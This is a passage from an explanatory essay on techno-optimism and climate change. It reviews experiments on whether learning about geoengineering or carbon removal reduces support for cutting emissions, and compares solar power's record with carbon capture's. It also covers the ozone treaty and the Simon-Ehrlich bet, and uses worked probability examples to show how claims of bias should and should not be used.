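*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence of moral hazard from an online survey of 984 American adults. Learning about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. This indirect effect doesn't show that overall support fell, because the same information could also have persuaded some readers that the problem was solvable and worth spending money on. The evidence that feeling less threatened lowers support is also weaker than the evidence that learning about carbon removal made people feel less threatened, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read but not how threatened they felt.

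The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, and this time discussing carbon removal did not reduce support for climate policy, according to a University of Michigan summary (CLOSUP, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*). Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) call the findings on carbon removal mixed and place the later experiments among the research suggesting that information about it can make people more concerned.

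In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) reported that reading about solar geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax. They asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on a national tax of $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Half first read a summary of solar geoengineering, and the rest read nothing about it. The tax won 68.7% of the vote among those who read the summary and 65.5% among those who didn't.

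Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.172). It became statistically significant, at 3.5 points (p = 0.040), only after Cherry and colleagues adjusted for other differences between people. Some of these adjustments are questionable because they used opinions people gave after reading about geoengineering, such as whether the tax would work and whether it would hurt the local economy. If the information changed those opinions, adjusting for them compares groups that are no longer alike, which defeats the purpose of random assignment.

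Support rose by about 6 points among people with egalitarian or community-minded views and hardly changed among those who favoured hierarchy or individual self-reliance. But the researchers also measured these worldviews after people had read the text. The safest conclusion is that the experiment showed no sign of a drop in support.

Cherry and colleagues also mention an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which describing solar geoengineering as a major solution did reduce support for cutting emissions. This result may be the most relevant to techno-optimism, since a neutral summary of a risky proposal gives readers little reason to expect a fix.

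### What people do with their own money

Voting in an imaginary referendum costs people nothing, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans the chance to donate real money. They had compared five earlier papers on solar geoengineering and thought three weaknesses might explain the conflicting results. In some experiments, participants could guess the purpose. Some lacked a comparison group that also read about climate change, so any effect could have come from being reminded of the problem rather than from learning about a remedy. Others measured only what people said.

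Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their experiment by advertising it as a study about current topics. Everyone read a text about abortion, one about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a third chosen at random. The third text discussed climate change with solar geoengineering, climate change with emissions cuts, or racism. Participants earned up to £0.30 for correctly answering questions about the texts, and they could keep the money or donate it to one of three charities, including one that dealt with climate change. They could also click on links to real petitions, and they answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans.

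| Outcome | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

People who read about solar geoengineering did not differ significantly from those who read about racism on any of these measures. Because an experiment can miss a real difference, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which sets the largest effect that would count as negligible and checks whether the data rule out any larger rise or fall. They ruled out changes of 5 percentage points or more in the share of people who donated to the climate charity, and of about 0.2 points or more on the two five-point scales.

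Whether that is negligible is debatable. About 15% of people donated to the climate charity at all, so a fall of 4 points would pass the test even though it would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors. The estimate was a rise of 0.6 points (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to +4), so a loss that large is unlikely but a smaller one is possible.

The one significant difference, in the last row of the table, is that people who read about solar geoengineering had weaker intentions to cut their emissions than people who read about ordinary ways of doing so. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as moral hazard, because the geoengineering group's intentions were about the same as those of people who read nothing about the climate. Reading about cutting emissions may have strengthened intentions, rather than reading about geoengineering weakening them. Outside the experiment, if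 articles about geoengineering replace articles about heat pumps, the public may still lose some encouragement to cut emissions, even though the geoengineering articles do no harm themselves.

The text about geoengineering was a short, neutral description of its risks and benefits, and it came with two texts on unrelated subjects. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that this may have been too subtle to affect anyone. More than half the participants were liberal, and the experiment tested members of the public, not the officials who set climate policy. In a climate disaster game by Andrews and colleagues, which they cite, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, though players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Fear of moral hazard might therefore affect policy even if the public shows none.

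In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran three experiments on people who didn't know they were taking part, with about 340,000 observations in total. They paid for Facebook advertisements from a large American environmental group. Some advertisements mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal, and others dealt only with cutting emissions. They counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

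In the first experiment, about 172,000 people saw an advertisement and 1.9% of them liked the page. Mentioning solar geoengineering made no significant difference in any of the four audiences. Across all three experiments, only extreme messages had much effect, such as one that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action".

A like is a very small commitment and hard to interpret. When an advertisement promoting geoengineering as sensible policy gets more likes, Merk and Wagner take this as a sign that geoengineering is displacing interest in emissions cuts. When one attacking geoengineering gets more likes, they take it as a sign of greater support for emissions cuts. But somebody who likes the page may just care about the environment and not have read the message closely. Merk and Wagner's evidence is strongest on the narrower point that mentioning geoengineering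 in a balanced way does not put people off a group that campaigns for emissions cuts.

Several things could explain why the articles about floating cities had an effect when information about geoengineering mostly didn't. The small samples could have exaggerated that effect, or participants who read about climate inventions and then answered questions about the environment could have guessed what the researchers wanted. Meijers and Rutjens also compared an optimistic message with a sceptical one, which should produce a bigger gap than comparing a neutral message with no message.

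The messages also affected people's expectations differently. An article about cures and electric cars suggests that experts are already succeeding. A description of solar geoengineering introduces an untested and rather alarming idea, which a reader can understand without expecting it to work. These experiments are therefore much stronger evidence about the effect of learning that a fix is possible than about the effect of becoming confident that it will arrive. That confidence is difficult to change in a short experiment. Even the readers of the two newspaper articles differed by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in how far they thought science could solve climate problems.

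### Can hope itself do harm?

Even if confidence in technology can make people passive, hope about the climate may not always do the same, because people are hopeful for different reasons. Ojala, who studies how young people cope with climate change, distinguishes constructive hope from hope based on denial. For example, a teenager's hope is constructive if she thinks emissions will fall because people like her are pushing for change, but it is based on denial if she is hopeful because she thinks scientists are exaggerating.

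*Understanding the role of hope in climate change risk perception* (Castellini, Pinel and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of hope from positive psychology that is close to constructive hope. It combines agency (the motivation to succeed at something) with pathways (the means of doing it). By this definition, a woman has hope if she wants to cut her heating emissions and knows that she can get a grant for a heat pump, but not if she merely assumes that the problem will go away.

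Castellini and colleagues surveyed 1,011 Italians in May 2022 and found that hope helped explain differences in how risky people thought climate change was. They did not test whether hope makes people act, and the research they review is divided. In some of it, people with little hope tend to deny that the problem is serious and make less effort, while hopeful people are more involved in climate solutions. Other work suggests that hope makes the risk seem smaller, which could reduce the motivation to act.

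Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure hope. The scale that Castellini and colleagues used covers both what people think they can do themselves and what they think society can do. Someone who trusts society to deal with the problem could therefore get a fairly high score without planning to do anything.

The benefit of further effort is the difference between the chance of a good outcome with it and the chance without it. Someone in despair might put both chances at 5%, and someone confident of a technological fix might put both at 95%. Although one is far more hopeful than the other, neither sees anything to gain from effort. A third person who thinks the chance is 20% without effort and 60% with it is less hopeful than the techno-optimist but has far more reason to act, because she thinks effort would raise the chance by 40 percentage points.

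The evidence fits this distinction reasonably well. In the Dutch survey, techno-optimists, defined as people who think innovation alone is enough (a high g₀), were less willing to contribute. In Australian research that Castellini and colleagues cite, people who thought that action against climate change wouldn't work, and so saw little difference between g₁ and g₀, also tended to see climate change as less of a risk. *A psychological network approach to engagement with climate change in Dutch youth* suggests strengthening self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what is needed, to get young people more involved. But most of this evidence is correlational, and taking action may itself make people more hopeful.

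To test this directly, researchers would ask people for both estimates and then change one at a time. The same good news can raise either estimate. A reader who learns that solar panels have become very cheap may conclude that emissions will now fall without any new laws, which raises g₀. She may instead conclude that a law to close coal plants has become affordable, which raises g₁ and gives her a reason to vote for the law.

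## How often have the expected technologies arrived?

Some climate technologies have done much better than experts expected, and others much worse. Solar power became cheap far faster than official projections suggested, while companies never built most of the carbon capture plants they announced. Confidence in technology is a bias only if it goes beyond this record, so we need to know which technology someone is counting on and what they expect it to do.

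### Solar power beat the projections

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared 2,905 projections of solar costs with what happened. Nine teams had produced the projections, using the kind of economic models that inform the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The cost of installing solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%.

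The gap between the projected and actual rates of decline compounds into a very large error over ten years. A solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, and at least $54 at the most optimistic one. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which brought the 2020 cost down to $20.

Projections of solar installation were also too low. Solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for three decades, doubling about every two years. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind installation has continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015.

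Modellers call these figures projections because they show what would follow from certain assumptions, and some of those assumptions were bad. Many teams set a "floor" on the cost of solar power, and real costs fell below several of these floors. Teams also limited how fast solar could spread, because a model in which solar becomes very cheap may show it being installed faster than anyone could build it. But every such limit made the projections more pessimistic.

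A simpler method did better. Wright's law is the observation that a technology's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. As a formula,

cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−w)

where X is the total produced so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was X₀, and w measures how fast people learn to make the product more cheaply. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, w is about 0.32 and ten doublings cut the cost by 89%. According to Way and colleagues, somebody who applied this rule to solar power in 2010 came closer to the 2020 cost than any of the official projections did.

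Under Wright's law, costs fall as people produce more of a technology, so somebody has to buy the expensive early versions. If costs instead fell simply because time passed, waiting for cheap technology would do no harm. Way and colleagues found that both assumptions predict costs about equally well, because production of a successful technology usually grows steadily for decades, so cost data alone can't show which is right. They also note that production doesn't lower costs by itself but tends to accompany things that do, such as research. Either way, solar panels would hardly have become so cheap if everyone had waited for the price to fall.

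Cheap solar power hasn't yet brought emissions down, either. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016. Fossil fuel emissions still rose slightly in 2025. Someone who correctly predicted in 2010 that solar would become very cheap would still have been wrong to conclude that emissions would be well below their 2010 level by now.

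### Carbon capture fell short

Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and buries it. It would let people keep burning some coal and gas while releasing much less carbon dioxide, so it appeals to anyone who hopes to avoid a bigger change.

*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) examined projects from 1972 to 2018 and found that 88% of the planned capacity never came into operation. For power stations, the figure was over 90%. If companies had built everything in the first big wave of plans, plants could now capture about 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2022 they could capture 0.04 billion tonnes, or about a thousandth of annual emissions.

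Companies have since announced a second wave of projects, which would raise capacity to 0.34 billion tonnes by 2030. How much capacity these projects add will depend mostly on how many fail.

| Assumption | Capacity in 2030 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Companies build everything they had announced by 2022 | 0.34 |
| 88% of planned capacity fails, as before | 0.07 |
| Plans double by 2025 and 45% fails | 0.37 |
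| Typical scenario that limits warming to 2°C | 0.3 |
| Typical scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C | 0.9 |

Kazlou and colleagues took the 45% failure rate from early plans for nuclear power stations in the United States, which they used as a hopeful comparison. They then limited later growth to the fastest rates that nuclear, wind or solar power had achieved at a similar stage. Only 10% of the climate scenarios they checked stayed within all their limits.

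These limits are forecasts based on the past, and similar reasoning in 2010 might have ruled out solar's later growth. But Kazlou and colleagues made several generous assumptions. The first wave of plans also mostly failed despite plenty of government support, so anyone who expects the second wave to go much better needs a reason.

### Why panels improved faster than plants

A factory can make millions of nearly identical solar panels a year. If a change to the production line saves money, the manufacturer soon finds out and applies it to every later panel. But engineers have to adapt each carbon capture plant to its site, and a project takes about five years on average from announcement to completion. They may therefore design the next plant before they have learned from the last one.

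Suppose that each doubling of production cuts the cost of both solar panels and carbon capture plants by 20%. Going from a million panels to a billion takes about ten doublings, which would cut their cost by 89%. Going from 40 capture plants to 80 takes only one doubling, which would cut their cost by 20%, even though the 40 extra plants might cost tens of billions of dollars. And 20% is too high for capture plants. Way and colleagues report that carbon capture costs have not declined in 50 years of commercial use, mostly by oil companies that pump the captured carbon dioxide underground to force out more oil. The cost of nuclear power, which also requires large, complicated plants, has risen.

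Size also affects who is willing to try a technology. A household can put six solar panels on a roof and lose little if they work poorly, but a company that builds a carbon capture plant may lose a billion dollars. Solar panels also make electricity, which people already buy. Captured carbon dioxide has few buyers, so most plants need a subsidy, a carbon tax or a law that forces companies to build them.

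Such laws can work. Kazlou and colleagues also looked at the equipment that removes sulphur from coal plants' smoke, which is also large and expensive but spread quickly in the 1980s as governments acted on acid rain. In their most optimistic calculations, carbon capture grows at the same rate, though they consider this unrealistic. Large plants can succeed, but they seem to depend much more on companies being required to build them.

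According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries belong to a minority whose costs have fallen for decades. Anyone who expects a new invention to follow solar's path is predicting an unusual result, unless they have evidence that its cost is already falling.

### How removal got into the climate scenarios

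Unlike carbon capture, carbon removal takes out carbon dioxide that is already in the air. Many scenarios for limiting warming rely heavily on it, and Anderson and Peters (2016) explain how this came about.

Researchers first estimate a carbon budget, which is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes some limit. For a likely chance of staying below 2°C, the budget from 2016 was between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the current rate. The researchers then use a model that combines the economy, energy and the climate to find the cheapest way to stay within the budget. If the model includes carbon removal, emissions can exceed the budget at first, and the excess can be removed from the air later.

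Paying later looks cheap because the models discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, spending $300 in 50 years counts the same as spending 300 / 1.05⁵⁰ = $26 today. So if the options are avoiding a tonne of emissions now for $100 or removing a tonne in 50 years for $300, the model selects removal. There are decent reasons to discount, such as that people will probably be richer by then. The bigger problem is that the models often assume perfect knowledge of future technology, so in their scenarios removal machines are always ready on schedule and always work.

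The main method in these scenarios was to grow plants, burn them for energy, and bury the carbon dioxide. The plants take carbon from the air as they grow, so burying it leaves less in the atmosphere. When Anderson and Peters wrote, there was one large demonstration facility in the world. The scenarios typically needed land one to two times the area of India, and many involved removing about as much carbon dioxide as the whole remaining carbon budget.

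The underestimates of solar power may have made this worse. A model that overestimates the cost of solar will also overestimate the cost of cutting emissions now, and so will schedule more of the cuts for later.

Anderson and Peters call this reliance "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal works as well as the models assume, delaying emissions cuts leads to a small, temporary overshoot of the temperature limit, but if it fails, the world could be heading for something like 4°C of warming. People who emitted very little would suffer most. Anderson and Peters support research into removal, but want governments to plan emissions cuts as if it will never work on a large scale.

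Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, replied that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in carbon removal was to blame for countries' slow progress. He has a point, since Anderson and Peters themselves wrote that policymakers mostly didn't realise how much removal the models assumed, and a technology politicians hadn't noticed can't have made them complacent. But the conclusion that 2°C was still achievable and affordable could have reassured them even if they didn't know it depended on removal.

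### Did promises make delay easier?

McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, make a broader version of this argument. They divide the history of climate policy into five phases, each with its own kind of target and hopes for technology.

| Climate summit | What the target limited | Technologies people hoped for |
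|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Greenhouse gases, at some safe level | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Annual emissions, by a percentage | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon dioxide concentration in the air | Carbon capture on fossil fuel plants |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Total emissions over time | Burning plants and burying the carbon |
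| Paris, 2015 | Temperature | The same, plus machines that filter the air |

In McLaren and Markusson's account, a new technology first appears as a cheaper way to meet a target. Governments then put off harder measures, and emissions continue. After some years the target can't be met without the technology, so modellers have to include it even if nobody has built it. When the technology falls short, a new promise replaces it. McLaren and Markusson think the next could be solar geoengineering. They don't accuse anyone of plotting this, since scientists and modellers may make each promise in good faith.

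Their most concrete example is "CCS-readiness". Companies could say that a new coal or gas plant was ready to have carbon capture equipment added later, which made it easier to get the plant built. These plants then produced emissions for years, and in most cases the equipment was never added. The promise of carbon capture might therefore have led directly to more emissions.

Lackner's objection still applies to most of this history. Nobody can know whether governments would have taxed coal in the 1990s without the prospect of carbon capture. They might have delayed anyway, because cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular, and then used whatever promise was available to justify the delay. McLaren and Markusson partly accept this, since they argue that politics and the promises shaped each other. Their examples come mainly from Britain, and they say little about solar and wind power,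 which governments promoted over the same period and which did arrive. A history that gave solar and wind as much space as carbon capture would be less gloomy, though it might still show that delay had done a lot of damage.

### How much removal is there now?

People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 5% of emissions, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). Conventional methods, mainly planting and restoring forests, account for 99.9% of this. Newer methods, such as filtering carbon dioxide from the air or turning plant waste into charcoal and burying it, remove 2 million tonnes.

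Edwards and colleagues compare countries' pledges with the most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C. All figures are in billions of tonnes a year.

| Year | Removal that countries have pledged | Removal in the scenarios | Of which newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 2035 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 2050 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 3.5 |

Newer removal methods are growing by 40% a year, much as solar power did. If that continues, they will remove about 0.011 billion tonnes in 2030, less than a sixth of what the scenarios include. To catch up by then, they would have to double every year. The outlook for 2050 looks better, because growth of about 35% a year until then would be enough to reach 3.5 billion tonnes. But few technologies grow that fast for 25 years. Edwards and colleagues say that these methods would have to grow at rates between those of solar panels and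 electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far.

Existing projects and those under construction would remove only 0.008 billion tonnes a year in 2030. Companies have recently built 20% of the removal capacity they planned, compared with 12% for carbon capture. Demand is also precarious, because Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for newer kinds of removal and recently changed the pace of its purchases.

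Argus Media reports UNEP's conclusion that even optimistic growth in carbon removal is unlikely to lower temperatures by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Removal could therefore help the world return from 1.7°C to 1.5°C of warming, but the evidence falls far short of supporting the expectation that it could undo 2.8°C.

### The ozone layer turned out well

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into this layer and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers called the theory unproven. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but many other uses continued. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing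 every spring.

Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which originally required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. By 2022, when the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP published their *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled substances. The ozone layer has not yet fully recovered, but the assessment projects that it will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

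Substitutes for CFCs were essential, since people weren't going to give up refrigerators. But companies developed them largely because they expected governments to restrict CFCs. DuPont, the biggest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and increased it again around 1986, when rules seemed likely. The treaty then gave every large producer a reason to switch, because none had to compete for long with rivals selling the cheaper old product.

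The Montreal Protocol also dealt with free riding. In the earlier example of a hundred equal countries, each saved 0.9 units by leaving the work to others. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs and related products with countries that stayed out, so a country in the example would gain by joining if the lost trade were worth more than 0.9 units to it. Poorer countries got later deadlines and money from a shared fund. Every country eventually joined.

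Ozone was an easier problem than climate change. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, while most of the world's energy comes from fossil fuels. The American government also estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the costs to them, so the most important country had a selfish reason to act. Even so, some of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to limit them too.

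Suppose someone had predicted in 1975 that the ozone problem would turn out well. She would have been right about the outcome even if she wrongly believed that nobody needed to do anything, so the outcome would not have revealed her mistake.

### A bet on the price of metals

Warnings can also be wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Terrible famines occurred in that decade, but none on that scale, and food production grew faster than the population. The economist Julian Simon thought that Ehrlich was wrong about resources in general. He argued that when something becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to find more of it, use less of it, or invent a substitute.

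In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues made a bet with Simon. They chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay Simon. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58% of their value.

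Simon was also lucky with the timing of the bet. Prices were high in 1980 after the turmoil of the 1970s, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski checked the same bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. But the price of metal over ten years was a poor test of whether humanity was heading for disaster, so those wins would not have supported his larger prediction. Metal prices rose in the 2000s, for example, mainly because China was building so much, and the world did not run out of copper.

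Simon's bet with Ehrlich on metal prices is an even poorer guide to the climate. When copper is scarce, its owners charge more, which encourages people to find more of it or use something else. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so unless governments tax emissions, filling it with carbon dioxide doesn't raise a price that would encourage people to look for alternatives. In 1995, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including that the planet would get warmer. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare rather than on the state of the environment.

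### What can a track record prove?

We can't work out how often promised technologies arrive from a list of only successes or only failures. The 88% failure rate for carbon capture is more informative because Kazlou and colleagues counted both. But it covers only carbon capture, so we can't apply it to solar panels or vaccines.

A good record may also depend on people worrying. Suppose people worried about 80 of 100 serious problems and solved 64 of those 80, or 80%. They ignored the other 20, and 4 of those went away, or 20%. Overall, 68 of the 100 problems turned out well, so someone could reasonably give the next problem a 68% chance. But if everyone hears this and stops worrying, the chance falls to 20%.

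People can also misread the same record in the other direction, by crediting alarm with preventing something that was never going to happen. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers that might have failed when the date changed, and very little went wrong. The preparation may have worked, but some countries that spent much less also had few problems, so part of the work was probably unnecessary. The ozone case is clearer because scientists could measure the chlorine and the damage, and saw the chlorine decline after countries stopped producing CFCs.

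### Dangers that would leave no observers

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes disasters that could kill everyone look rarer than they are. Humanity has survived every asteroid impact and volcanic eruption so far, but if one had wiped us out, nobody would be here to look at the record.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact during some period, about 500 would be hit. Suppose intelligent life later existed on every planet that escaped, but on only 10% of those that were hit. There would then be about 500 inhabited planets with no impact and 50 with one. Inhabitants who checked their planet's history would find an impact on only 50 of the 550 planets, or 9%, although the true risk was 50%. The error would be larger for worse disasters, and if intelligent life never existed after an impact,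 no inhabited planet would have one in its history.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the missing histories don't bias our estimates. The planets help show why one might think so. Suppose we think our planet was equally likely to have had a 50% risk or a 10% risk. Our history shows no impact.

| | If the risk was 50% | If the risk was 10% | Resulting chance that the risk was 10% |
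|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabited planets that have a clean record | 91% | 99% | 52% |
| All planets that are inhabited and have a clean record | 50% | 90% | 64% |

The first row takes our existence for granted, so it compares Earth only with other inhabited planets. Nearly all of them have records with no impact, whatever the risk, so our own record is almost no evidence about the risk. But our existence is also evidence, because planets are more likely to be inhabited when the risk is low. The second row includes that evidence and gives the same answer a distant astronomer would reach after seeing no impact. Survivorship bias can't affect her, so the second row needs no correction for it.

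Some philosophers deny that our own existence can count as evidence, since we could never have observed the alternative. An example by John Leslie makes their position look odd. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. Most people think he should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed the alternative. This favours Thomas, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

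If Thomas is right, our long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a one in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each century, we would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the risk is probably lower than that. But this reasoning works only for dangers that existed throughout that time, not for those people created recently. Most projected climate damage would leave plenty of observers, so the ordinary record of technologies and treaties is the better guide for climate change.

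## What does a finding of bias prove, and how can forecasts be corrected?

Someone who expects carbon removal to arrive on time may be optimistic by temperament and own shares in a removal company, and he may still be right. Psychologists may explain why he believes it, but whether the machines will work depends on chemistry and money. His optimism affects how far we should rely on his word when we can't check the facts ourselves, and it is a reason to use forecasting methods that depend less on the forecaster's temperament.

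### Explaining a belief doesn't refute it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. A woman who reads the time from a stopped clock has no good reason to believe it is three o'clock, but it may still be three. Likewise, if a man thinks the coast is safe only because the thought comforts him, his belief is not evidence that the coast is safe or that it will flood, so we should ignore it and look at whatever other evidence we have.

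C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made fun of this error in an essay from the 1940s. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel decides that he can explain an opponent's motives instead of refuting him. Lewis called this Bulverism and used a bank balance to show what is wrong with it. If someone claims to have plenty of money in his account, we have to add up the figures to find out whether he is right. His wishes matter only if he is wrong, because they may explain his mistake.

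Both sides of the climate debate can make the mistake of questioning an opponent's motives without addressing whether the belief is true. For example, a woman might say that her neighbour believes in clean planes only because he likes flying, and he might reply that she worries about warming only because she dislikes capitalism.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that people who learn about biases tend to notice them mainly in their opponents. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, and that she should apply this to herself too, but she was delighted to have something to use against experts. An acquaintance of his dismissed experts as overconfident and then made an elaborate forecast of his own.

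As evidence, Yudkowsky cites a 2006 paper by Taber and Lodge, in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to biases such as looking for flaws in unwelcome arguments. But that paper was about political knowledge, so his claim about knowledge of biases rests mostly on anecdotes. He is probably right that it is too easy to accuse people of bias. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* says he can easily think of biases to attribute to anyone who disagrees with him, but has trouble seeing how he could misuse mathematics in the same way. One safeguard is to ask whether we would make the same complaint about someone equally optimistic who agreed with us.

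### How much is reassurance worth?

Imagine 1,000 slopes above mountain villages, of which 200 are in danger of collapsing. Before anyone inspects a slope, its chance of being dangerous is 20%. A geologist visits each one and labels it "safe" or "dangerous". She labels 760 of the 800 safe slopes "safe", which is 95%.

If she is careful, she also calls 10% of the dangerous slopes safe, or 20 of the 200. She is then wrong about 20 of the 780 slopes she calls safe, so a slope she calls safe has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. If she is an optimist who calls 60% of the dangerous slopes safe, she is wrong about 120 of the 880 slopes she calls safe, and that chance rises to 13.6%.

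| Geologist | Calls a safe slope "safe" | Calls a dangerous slope "safe" | Chance of danger after she says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Optimistic | 95% | 60% | 13.6% |
| Says the same whatever she sees | 95% | 95% | 20% |

So if we learn that the geologist is an optimist, we should worry more than if we trusted her fully. But even in the worst case in the table, her reassurance is no evidence either way, and our estimate of the risk stays at the 20% we started with. Her saying "safe" should raise our estimate above 20% only if she says it more often about dangerous slopes than about safe ones.

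An optimist's warnings deserve attention too. If optimism makes her reluctant to warn, she might call only 4 of the 800 safe slopes dangerous. She would still warn about 80 of the dangerous ones, so 80 of her 84 warnings, or 95%, would be correct.

Hearing from more optimists may not help. If ten such geologists, with the error rates in the table, inspected a slope independently and all said "safe", the chance of danger would fall to about 0.3%. But if all ten had relied on the same optimistic report, their agreement would be no more informative than one opinion, and the chance would stay at 13.6%. So when many people are confident about a climate technology, we should ask how many of them have investigated it themselves.

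We can do these calculations only if we know what the geologist said about slopes that later collapsed. A personality test is a poor substitute, since Kube and colleagues found only a very weak link between optimism as a trait and how people responded to climate news. Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100, so any discount we apply to those forecasts is partly a guess. It is better to ask for the geologist's measurements, because the geologist's temperament hardly matters once someone else in the field has checked them.

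### Biases towards pessimism

Pessimists need the same scrutiny, since they may be subject to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than equally important good ones. Vivid examples can also mislead people. In a 1970s study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma did, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. Tornadoes are easier to picture and more likely to be on television.

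Journalists report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings, and readers encourage this focus on bad news. In 2023, Robertson and colleagues analysed headline tests from the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%. Someone who follows the news closely could easily overestimate how fast the world is getting worse.

Experts on a danger may also be unusually worried because worried people choose to study it. Suppose 100 geology students are asked how likely a certain volcano is to erupt this century. Twenty say 30% and eighty say 5%, for an average of 10%. Half of the more worried group and one in twenty of the others go on to study the volcano, which makes ten researchers who said 30% and four who said 5%. A survey of these experts would give an average of 23%, even if none of them had changed their estimate since they were students.

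Experts may worry because of the evidence they have studied, as well as because worried people are more likely to enter the field. Asking them what they believed before they entered it would help to separate the two explanations, though they may not remember accurately. Selection can also make experts too hopeful, since an engineer who thinks carbon removal won't work probably won't spend her career on it.

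*Comparative bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes discussions of threats to humanity's survival for listing biases without comparing their sizes. It also notes that most people assume others are biased against their view, not towards it. One strong bias can outweigh five weak ones, so counting biases doesn't show which way they lean overall. The direction can also differ between subjects. Cost modellers were too pessimistic about solar power for years, while companies were far too optimistic about carbon capture plants.

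### Forecasting from similar cases

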